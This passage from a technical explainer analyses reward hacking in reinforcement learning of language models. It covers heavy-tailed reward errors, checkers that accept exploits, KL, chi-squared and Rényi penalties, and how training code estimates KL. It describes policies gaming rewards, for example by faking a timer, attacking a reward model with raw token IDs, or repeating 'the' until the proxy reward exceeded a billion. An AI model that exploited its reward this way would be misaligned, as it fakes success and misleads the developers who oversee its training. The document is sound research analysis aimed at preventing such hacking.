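| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

Each tenfold increase in t makes the extreme values a thousand times rarer, but the KL divergence depends on that rarity only through its logarithm. The new distribution also draws those values a tenth as often. In the last row, even a penalty with β = 1,000 would subtract only 0.3 from a gain of 15.

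With a light tail, a small KL divergence can raise the mean only slightly. If P(X > t) = e⁻ᵗ, moving a probability of 10/t beyond t raises the mean by 10 and the KL divergence by about 10 nats, whether t is 1,000 or 1,000,000. A KL divergence of 0.15 nats can raise the mean by at most about 0.65, and one of 0.0003 nats by at most about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed distribution, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the mean, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the limit does.

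### From scores to a language model

A policy chooses tokens rather than scores, so Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models. They rely on two features of ordinary RL on text: adding a token has only one possible result, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The construction multiplies each response's probability by one of the same two factors as before, chosen only by the response's score. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the reweighted and original distributions is the same whether it is computed over responses or over scores. A policy can reproduce the reweighted distribution one token at a time by giving each next token its probability under that distribution, given the preceding tokens.

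If the initial policy's proxy rewards have a heavy upper tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can barely change at such a small divergence. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, in which optimisation leaves the true reward no better than it started, catastrophic Goodhart.

The word "catastrophic" can overstate the harm. In the last row of the table, only one response in 100,000 has changed, so a reasoning model that behaved this way would solve almost exactly as many problems as before. Training would have achieved nothing, but it would have done little damage unless the rare responses were themselves dangerous.

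The formula for the penalised optimum also fails when errors are heavy-tailed. Z, the total that the formula divides by, is infinite for every β, so there is no optimum and the objective can increase without limit.

A real model's response length is limited, so it has finitely many possible responses and its rewards have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well up to that point. Z is then finite, but rare responses can dominate it. With the t⁻³ tail and β = 100, a one-in-13-billion response that scores 2,330 gets about as much weight as all ordinary responses together.

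### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues also prove a result in the penalty's favour. If the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β falls toward zero.

This happens because the optimal policy weights each response by exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so an independent error multiplies the weight of good and bad responses by the same amount on average. The policy ends up with the same distribution of true reward as if the error did not exist. The same argument applies to correctness, even though it has an upper limit. If the initial policy is right 30% of the time and β is 0.5, adding independent normal noise to a perfect correctness score leaves the optimal policy's accuracy at 76%.

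Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study bounded true rewards with a different optimiser, best-of-N selection. It draws N responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This moves the output at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats from the initial policy, or 5.2 nats for N = 512. Gui and colleagues prove that, with independent error, the outcome for very large N depends on the tail:

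- With normal error, the true reward approaches its maximum.
- With Laplace error, whose tails are exponential, it levels off below the maximum. For a policy that starts at 30% accuracy, an error scale of 0.5 gives a limit of 76%.
- With heavy-tailed error, it returns to the initial policy's average, because an extreme score no longer carries any information about quality.

In simulations with N up to 512, heavy-tailed errors did not always make the true reward fall. Gui and colleagues drew errors from Student's t distributions, which are all heavy-tailed but approach the normal distribution as their degrees of freedom increase. With 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, the true reward rose and then fell. With 30, it was still rising at N = 512. The theorem predicts an eventual fall there too, but at a far larger N. For a developer with a fixed training budget, whether extreme errors are common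 enough to appear during training matters more than whether the tail is formally heavy.

### When errors depend on correctness

Independence is a strong assumption that no fallible pass/fail checker satisfies. Such a checker can err only by passing wrong answers or failing right ones, so its error always depends on whether the answer is correct. This dependence is why exploits kept their share of accepted answers in the earlier examples, even though a score of 0 or 1 cannot be heavy-tailed.

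Kwa and colleagues give an example with light-tailed error. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but it has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is exactly 0 elsewhere. A score above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from a mediocre response with a large positive error as from an excellent one. The average true reward never exceeds 1, however high a score the developer demands. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, those near 1 are the most likely to score high.) If the error were normal and independent of the true reward, the average true reward would grow without limit as the required score rose.

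Reasoning models are at risk if a reward model's scores vary more for wrong answers than for right ones. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed and their variance is largest at some level of true reward, best-of-N selection converges to that level, which may be worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where selection failed, the scores still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

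Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, measured how common this pattern is. They used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, mostly in mathematics and programming. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average score but wrong answers had the larger variance.

The formula for the penalised optimum shows what this would do under a KL penalty. If the scores of right and wrong answers are both normal, moving to the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

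exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)/β − (σ_w² − σ_c²)/(2β²) ]

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. For one reward model on grade-school mathematics, Yano and colleagues report means of 6.4 and 2.5 and variances of 2.2 and 7.5. Treat these figures as if they described a single problem that the initial policy solves 30% of the time. Accuracy at the optimum is then 54% with β = 3 and peaks at 64% with β = 1.36. It is back to 30% with β = 0.68, and with β = 0.5 it is below 3%. So there is a best strength for the penalty, and weakening it further does serious harm even though no tail is heavy.

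This calculation extends the normal curve well beyond most of the observed scores, and real results are milder. With the same reward model, Yano and colleagues found that best-of-N accuracy over all problems rose from 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192. But on one group of problems, accuracy fell from 16% to 5% as N increased.

### Which reasoning rewards can have heavy tails

The theorem needs scores that are occasionally enormous, which rules out most of the rewards that developers use for reasoning.

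**Scores between 0 and 1.** These include exact matches, the share of unit tests passed, a judge's grade on a fixed scale and the probability of the reference answer. None can be heavy-tailed. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far the average of such a score can move:

change in the average ≤ √(KL/2)

At 0.0003 nats the average score can change by at most 1.2 percentage points, and at 0.15 nats by at most 27. This cap applies to accuracy as well as to the proxy reward. At 2 nats it reaches 1, the whole range of the score, so it no longer limits anything. For a policy that already scores 0.6, it stops limiting gains at 0.32 nats. These KL values are totals for a whole response, and Ziegler et al. and Cohen et al. allowed their trained policies around 10 nats or more.

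For a rare exploit, the exact KL divergence required is more informative than the bound from Pinsker's inequality. Raising an exploit from one in a million responses to 10% requires a divergence of 1.06 nats, whereas Pinsker's inequality would allow a change of 73 percentage points at that divergence. Making the exploit nearly universal requires about 14 nats. A bounded reward therefore rules out the theorem's large gains at near-zero KL divergence, but a policy can still exploit it completely at a moderate divergence.

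Some reference-based rewards use the log-probability that the model gives to the reference answer after its reasoning. This cannot exceed 0, so the reward cannot have the heavy upper tail that the theorem requires. Subtracting the log-probability of the answer without any reasoning still leaves the reward bounded above, because it only shifts the maximum for a given prompt and a fixed scoring model.

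The lower tail has no such limit, and it can also allow the average reward to rise with little KL divergence. Suppose 99% of responses score −2 and 1% score −300, for an average of about −5. Eliminating the bad 1% raises the average by 3 with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats. This may be a real improvement, or the policy may only have learned to avoid a phrasing that made the reference answer look unlikely. Either way, the gain is limited because the average can never rise above 0. The argument also assumes a fixed scoring model. If the policy being trained supplies the probabilities, the reward for the same text changes during training, which the theorem does not cover.

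A developer could instead divide the probability of the reference answer after reasoning by its probability without reasoning. This ratio has a maximum for each prompt, but the maximum can be enormous. If the answer's probability without reasoning is one in a trillion, the ratio can reach a trillion.

A ratio can also be heavy-tailed when its logarithm is light-tailed. If the log ratio exceeds s with probability e⁻³ˢ, which is a light tail, then the ratio exceeds t with probability t⁻³, the heavy tail in the table above. A normally distributed log ratio gives a lognormal ratio, which is also heavy-tailed. Up to its maximum, a ratio reward can therefore behave as the theorem describes. The same is true of a reward equal to a program's speed-up over a baseline. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the policy makes the timer falsely record one microsecond, the score is 10 million.

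A reward model usually ends in a layer that can output any number, so its scores have no built-in maximum. Whether their errors are heavy-tailed is therefore an empirical question.

### Measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. These texts are closer to the theorem's setting because they come from a language model.

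Pythia's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the rewards are probably light-tailed, and infer that the errors are too, since heavy-tailed errors would normally make the total score heavy-tailed.

Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring texts with an algorithm that started from a sequence of tokens and repeatedly swapped tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24, about 2.6 above the average for Llama's texts, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in average reward. In the heavy-tailed example above, a divergence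 of 0.15 nats produced a gain of 15.

Light tails give little protection when the penalty is too weak. If β is below about 0.002, producing this sequence scores higher than leaving Llama unchanged, because 2.6 points of reward exceed the penalty on some 1,335 nats of divergence. R1-Zero's β was 0.001, although its rewards were on a different scale.

Later measurements on reasoning tasks also point to light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines scores from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for responses to AIME 2024 questions. The distributions were lopsided and had several peaks, but in all nine additional cases the top 20% of scores fitted a normal curve. Yano and colleagues fitted several families of distributions to scores on competition mathematics. For correct answers scored by a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork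 model, a normal curve passed a test of fit on 45% of problems. A curve that allowed asymmetry passed on 65%, and one that allowed heavier tails passed on 44%.

Heavy tails could still appear further out. The top 20% of scores reveals little about one-in-a-million responses, and Gui and colleagues prove that a small heavy-tailed component can leave the results of any finite sample almost unchanged. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out another limitation. Kwa and colleagues pooled scores across many queries, which can hide differences between the tails for individual prompts. This matters because the penalised objective treats each prompt separately.

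In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of the reward scores for each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from "light" to "heavy". But they rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and called a tail heavy when many responses scored near the maximum. The rescaled scores are bounded, so these results are not evidence that the condition in Kwa and colleagues' theorem holds.

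### Whether training finds these policies

Kwa and colleagues prove that policies with high proxy reward and low KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. They think training is more likely to keep increasing both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, which might let the true reward grow too.

One obstacle to exploiting these errors, as with any very rare exploit, is that training has to sample the high-scoring responses before it can reinforce them. In the power-law example, a run as long as R1-Zero's would include about five responses that score above 100, but probably none above 1,000.

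GRPO also removes much of the incentive to seek more extreme scores, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one of 16 responses gets a huge score and the rest get 0, that response's advantage is 3.87 whether its score is ten or ten million. The update pushes the policy toward using the exploit more often, whereas the theorem's policies keep the exploit rare and make it more extreme.

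Kwa and colleagues are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence near a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme the exploits are. Once the exploits account for most of the reward, the policy gains more by using the allowed KL divergence to make them more extreme than by using it to keep its other responses good. They expect the true reward to end up near its starting level, but they argue this informally and don't prove it.

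Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with PPO, using code that adjusted the KL penalty weight β to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. They treated one reward model as the true reward and created a proxy by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Partway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later, its responses were full of the word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. The policy could find this exploit gradually, by using "the" a little more each time. The researchers note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

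Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made a reward heavy-tailed without changing how responses ranked. They used GRPO with a KL penalty to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on conversations, and raised the size of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward generally kept rising, but the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The collapse came at larger KL divergences, so this looks like ordinary over-optimisation made worse by extreme rewards, rather than the theorem's large gains in proxy reward at almost no KL divergence.

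In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the reward unaltered and trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model by passing it raw token numbers, which the reward model read with its own, different vocabulary. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became much heavier than a normal distribution's. The attacked model's scores kept rising, while a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell. Stricter measures of distance reduced both effects. The experiment shows that a reward model can look light-tailed on ordinary text and still give extreme scores to text that a policy learns to write. It does not show that the theorem's condition held at the start, because that condition concerns responses from the initial policy, and these rewards came from a policy trained to find the reward model's weaknesses.

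## Stricter measures of distance than KL

A KL penalty allows rare, high-scoring errors because it grows only with the logarithm of a probability ratio. If the trained policy gives a response 1,000 times as often as the initial policy did, each occurrence contributes ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the average. At 1,000,000 times as often, each occurrence contributes only 13.8. Several researchers have proposed measures that grow faster with the ratio.

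### Chi-squared and Rényi divergence

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. With π for the trained policy and π_ref for the initial one, it is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − 1

In the first example with responses A, B and C, the exploiting policy had a KL divergence of 0.78 nats from the initial policy, about three times the better policy's 0.24 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is 2.8, about seven times the better policy's 0.4.

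Rényi divergence has an adjustable order α, here greater than 1. It averages a power of the ratio, then takes a logarithm:

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ π(y) · [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]^(α−1)

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as α approaches infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. It never decreases as α rises, so 1 + χ² is at least e^KL. A policy 10 nats from the initial one, the distance Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, therefore has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000.

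The t⁻³ example, in which a policy moves a probability of 10/t to scores above t, shows the difference. The average score rises by about 15 in every row:

| Threshold t | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Order-2 Rényi (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 100,000 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 million | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 100 million | 18.4 |

As t increases from 1,000 to 1,000,000, KL falls toward zero while the order-2 Rényi divergence rises from 11.5 to 18.4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average score by more than σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of scores under the initial policy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from that policy. Here σ is about 0.87, so any policy that raises the average score by 15 must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 300.

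The argument holds only if σ is finite. If the tail is t⁻¹·⁵, σ is infinite, and moving a probability of 10/t above t = 1,000,000 raises the average by 30 with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.1. Raising t further pushes the divergence toward zero. So chi-squared also fails if the tail is heavy enough.

### A lower bound on the true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use the same inequality to prove a guarantee about the true reward. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the behaviour of some base policy, which for a language model would be the initial policy. In their traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as cars drive the way people do. A policy trained on average speed alone parks a car on the on-ramp, which speeds up highway traffic but leaves the cars behind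 the parked one waiting indefinitely.

Their theorem covers any policy that never does anything the base policy has zero probability of doing:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². The remainder's average can rise by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

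On the question that the initial policy answers correctly 30% of the time and exploits 10% of the time, correctness and acceptance have a correlation of 0.80. The filtered model, which keeps only accepted answers, has a chi-squared divergence of 1.5 from the initial policy. The theorem guarantees that its accuracy is at least 58%, and its actual accuracy is 75%. A policy that gives only the exploit earns the same proxy reward at a chi-squared divergence of 9. The theorem guarantees nothing for that policy, which has an accuracy of zero.

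The guarantee covers only the average true reward, so it is weaker than it may sound. Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as exploiting its proxy only if its true reward falls below the base policy's. On the hard problem, where the base policy produces 1% correct answers and 5% exploits, the filtered model answers correctly 17% of the time and exploits the checker 83% of the time. Their definition doesn't count this as exploitation, because accuracy rose. They also prove that on some tasks the bound never rises above zero, even though some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward.

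### Results in five environments

A penalty can compare the actions that two policies take in each situation, or it can compare their occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy ends up in each situation and takes each action there. The distinction matters when actions have lasting effects. In a simulator of insulin dosing, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on action distributions alone cannot, in general, guarantee an improvement in true reward.

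For a language model that writes a single response to each prompt, the two comparisons are the same, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it gets. With KL, they are also the same token by token, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They can differ for an agent that uses tools, because the tools' results can vary.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in four simulated environments and on one language task. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy reward leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause. In the insulin simulator, it prioritizes keeping the cost of insulin low. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. For the language task, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on scores from a 70-million-parameter reward model and treated an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true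 reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better.

| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
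| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty performed badly in every environment, so both kinds of divergence penalty were useful. Outside the grid world, applying the penalty to occupancy instead of actions usually helped more than replacing KL with chi-squared. But in single-response reasoning tasks, switching from actions to occupancy makes no difference, so these tasks can't benefit from the change that usually helped more.

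On the language task, the main advantage of chi-squared over KL was reliability. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained policies' responses with the base policy's, the median win rate was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. Across the five runs, win rates ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% with chi-squared but from 11.9% to 53.8% with KL, because one KL run had exploited its reward model. The best weights were chosen using the true reward, which a developer normally can't do.

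### Learning from a fixed set of preferences

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a guarantee for a different kind of training, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of n human comparisons between responses sampled from the initial policy. A common method for this is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the formula for the KL-penalised optimum to avoid training a separate reward model. It treats β · ln z as a response's reward, up to a constant, where z is the ratio of the response's new probability to its initial one. Huang and colleagues replace ln z with z + ln z, a one-line code change that amounts to penalising chi-squared plus KL.

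For any policy, let C be 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from the initial policy. With high probability, the new method's true reward falls short of that policy's by at most a constant times √(C/n). The data therefore only has to cover one good policy well. DPO's data requirement depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, since training might produce that policy.

Chi-squared divergence limits how much a reward model's error can grow as the policy moves away from the initial one. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the initial policy's responses is ε, its average error on another policy's responses is at most about ε · √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the other policy's divergence from the initial one. For ε = 0.05, this bound is about 0.1 at a divergence of 3 and about 5 at a divergence of 10,000.

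The theorem assumes that:

- people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two true rewards;
- the true rewards are bounded, and so are the rewards that the candidate policies imply;
- the model can represent the best policy under the new penalty, and training finds the best fit to the data.

The constant grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, and the best β depends on C, which nobody knows beforehand. The theorem also doesn't cover RL with a checker, where the policy generates new responses and the checker scores them.

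An example from Huang and colleagues shows both the benefit and the drawback of the stricter penalty. The initial policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two other answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have a probability of 1/(2n). For large n, there is about a 14% chance that the comparisons include neither, and a reward model may then rank them the wrong way round. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, the KL-penalised optimum gives the worthless answer 50% of the time, compared with about 0.4% under the combined penalty. But if the reward model had ranked them correctly, the combined penalty would have held the best answer to the same 0.4%. Such caution makes sense when the reward for a rare response is a guess, but much less when a checker can verify the response.

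### Rényi penalties and extreme rewards

Zhang and colleagues analyse what happens when training limits the Rényi divergence instead of KL. The best policy within the limit multiplies each response's initial probability by

max(R − t, 0)^(1/(α−1))

up to a normalising factor, where R is the response's reward and t is a threshold set by the limit. At order 2, a response's weight grows in proportion to its reward above the threshold, whereas under KL it grows exponentially. In the t⁻³ example with β = 100, a one-in-13-billion response scoring 2,330 got about as much weight under KL as all ordinary responses together. At order 2 with a threshold of 0, its share would be about one in eight million.

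They also prove that limiting the Rényi divergence limits the average proxy reward, provided the tails shrink at least as fast as e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This covers many heavy-tailed distributions, which have low values of θ, but not power laws such as t⁻³. The bound is loose. For θ = 0.5 and order 2, it allows the average to rise by more than 300 times the reward's scale when the divergence is zero, even though the average cannot rise at all in that case. The simpler σ√χ² bound shrinks to zero as the divergence does, and it also covers t⁻³. Both bounds apply to the proxy reward and do not establish what happens to the true reward.

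In the experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, Zhang and colleagues trained for up to 1,500 steps with a KL penalty and with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Raising scores to the eighth power turns a score of 0.5 into 0.004 and 2 into 256, so a few responses dominate. Under the Rényi penalties, the stronger reward model's score rose and then levelled off, whereas under KL it collapsed. In the attack on a Skywork reward model, orders 2 and 4 also prevented the later decline in the second model's score, and order 4 thinned the upper tail of the rewards most.

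These results are suggestive, but the comparison with KL isn't quite fair. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout, and since Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, a higher order also meant a stronger penalty. KL with a larger β might also have prevented the collapse. They repeated the experiment with heavy-tailed noise added to the reward, but the curves they present cover only orders 2 to 10, without a KL run for comparison.

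Their main numerical evidence of heavy tails is the average of e^(−0.4 × reward). In the KL run, the eighth power raised this average from 1.8 to about 5.8 million. Because of the minus sign, very low rewards account for that large value. The upper tail is the one that matters for the theorem, and their evidence about it comes from plots.

### Pass/fail rewards keep the same mix

With a pass/fail checker, replacing KL with any of these measures doesn't change the mix of accepted answers at the optimum. Under chi-squared and Rényi penalties, as under KL, each response's initial probability is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Exploits in the 30% and 10% example therefore still make up 25% of accepted answers. For a single problem, changing the measure only changes which policy is optimal at a given β.

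*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. The stricter measures have the same limitation. Gradient regularisation, proposed in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is instead meant to steer training toward regions where the reward is more accurate.

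The choice of measure matters when problems differ in difficulty. If the checker accepts a fraction s of the initial policy's answers, maximising E[R] − β · χ² raises that fraction to s + s(1 − s)/(2β), capped at 1. With β = 0.05, an acceptance rate of 20% rises to 100%, 5% rises to 53%, and 1% rises to 11%. A KL penalty with the same β raises all three to nearly 100%. The chi-squared penalty therefore limits exploits on hard problems, where they are most likely to outnumber correct answers, but it limits correct answers by the same factor.

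### The price of a rare correct solution

Reasoning RL is supposed to make some rare responses common. Suppose the initial policy solves a problem once in a million attempts. Raising that solution's probability costs at least the following:

| New probability | KL (nats) | Order-2 Rényi (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 12.4 | 250,000 |
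| Nearly 100% | 13.8 | 13.8 | 1 million |

The penalties are the same for an exploit that starts out equally rare. Under a chi-squared penalty, the solution can reach 50% only if β is about 0.000001 or lower. At that setting, any accepted response that started above two in a million could reach 100%, so the penalty would offer almost no protection. Under KL, the solution can reach 50% with β as high as 0.07.

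The penalties in the Rényi column look milder, and once a response takes over completely, every order gives the same penalty as KL. A Rényi penalty therefore does most against the policies in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, whose exploits stay rare, and less against an exploit that becomes universal. The first row shows the difficulty for training. With β = 0.04, raising a solution's probability from one in a million to 0.1% gains 0.001 in reward. The KL penalty for that step is 0.0002, but the order-2 Rényi penalty is 0.028. Training that climbs in small steps would stop long before the solution's reward exceeded its penalty.

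In less extreme cases, the required divergence is modest. Raising accuracy from 1% to 90% requires 3.8 nats of KL and a chi-squared divergence of 80. Raising it from 16% to 78% on a single problem, roughly R1-Zero's average improvement on AIME, would require a chi-squared divergence of less than 3. These are minimums for a policy that changes only how often it is right. Real training also changes wording and length, and over thousands of tokens those changes multiply into very large probability ratios.

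### Measures that preserve variety

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also worried that a divergence penalty would hold the policy back on hard problems, so they removed it there. They sampled eight answers per problem from the initial policy. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they applied the penalty only to problems where at least six answers were correct. They wanted to stop RL from narrowing the range of solutions a model can find.

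They replaced the usual KL with measures that penalise the policy for abandoning what the initial policy did. One is forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the formula and averages over the initial policy's responses. Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. They trained the model to write database queries, then counted how many problems it solved at least once in several attempts:

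| Training | Database queries, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no divergence | 67.7% | 52.4% |
| Usual KL | 71.8% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 72.4% | 60.2% |

The usual KL penalty preserved variety on the training task about as well as the alternatives did, but on mathematics, which the model had not trained on, it did worse than no penalty. When Li, Zhou and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty to every problem in the training set, the share of database problems solved within 16 attempts rose to 76.6%, but single-attempt accuracy fell from 62.8% to 57.4%, slightly below GRPO without a divergence penalty.

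Forward KL penalizes making a rare response common much less than the usual KL does. Raising a one-in-a-million response to 50% gives a forward KL of only 0.69 nats, because the initial policy's other responses become half as likely. This penalty therefore allows a rare exploit to become common as readily as a rare correct solution. Li, Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy and variety, but did not test whether their policies exploited the reward.

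## How training code computes the penalty

Training code estimates the KL divergence from the tokens it samples, because it can't sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token responses. The choice of estimator and where the code applies it determine whether training optimises the penalised objective or a different one.

### Three estimates

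Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, describes three estimates, now known as k1, k2 and k3. For a sampled token, let r be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the trained policy:

- k1 = −ln r
- k2 = ½ (ln r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − ln r

Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.4, so r = 0.5. If we treat all other tokens as one token, its probability has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, and the exact KL divergence is 0.105 nats.

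| Estimate | If the code samples the token | If it samples another | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.288 | 0.105 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.041 | 0.121 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.046 | 0.105 |

k1 is right on average but noisy, and single values can be negative although KL never is. k3 adds r − 1, which averages zero over the policy's own samples, so it cancels much of the noise without changing the average. k2 also has little noise, but its average is slightly wrong.

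Schulman compared k1, k2 and k3 on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.4 times for k2 and k3. When the true KL was 0.5, k3's standard deviation was only slightly lower than k1's (1.7 times the true value, compared with 2 times), and k2 overestimated the KL by 25% on average.

k3 becomes unreliable when the trained policy is much narrower than the reference policy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, give an example with normal distributions and a true KL of 1.13. In four runs of 10,000 samples each, k1 averaged 1.13 every time, while k3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98. RL often narrows a policy's output, so a chart of k3 may understate how far the policy has moved.

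### In the reward or in the loss

The code can subtract β times the estimate from the response's reward, treating the estimate as a fixed number. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT did this with k1. The code can instead add β times the estimate to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does with k3.

These choices give different gradients because changing the policy affects the KL divergence through both the log ratio of each response and how often the policy gives that response. Differentiating an estimate in the loss captures only the change in the log ratio, so a good estimate of the KL divergence can have a wrong or even useless gradient.

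Each version of the penalty pushes on a sampled token with a certain strength. In the table below, positive numbers push the token's probability down and negative numbers push it up. For the exact KL divergence, the strength is the log ratio, so tokens that have become more common go down and tokens that have become rarer go up. Liu and colleagues derive the strengths for the three versions in the loss, and the same method gives the other two:

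| Version | Token rose from 0.2 to 0.4 | Rose from 0.001 to 0.9 | Fell from 0.2 to 0.001 | Matches the intended KL? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | 0.69 | 6.8 | −5.3 | Yes |
| k2 in loss | 0.69 | 6.8 | −5.3 | Yes |
| k3 in loss | 0.50 | 1.0 | −199 | No |
| k1 in loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| k3 in reward | 0.19 | 5.8 | 194 | No |

**k1 in the loss** pushes down the probability of every sampled token equally, regardless of the reference policy. Because probabilities must sum to 1, these pushes cancel on average and leave only noise.

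k3 is never negative, so using it as a penalty in the reward penalises a token for any change in its probability from the reference policy. If a token has become less likely, the penalty makes it even less likely, which moves the policy further from the reference.

**k3 in the loss** pushes in the right direction but with the wrong strength. Its downward push never exceeds 1, however rare the token was at the start, while its upward push has no limit. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that for a single choice it follows the forward KL, which swaps the two policies. The optimum is then

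π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − R(y))

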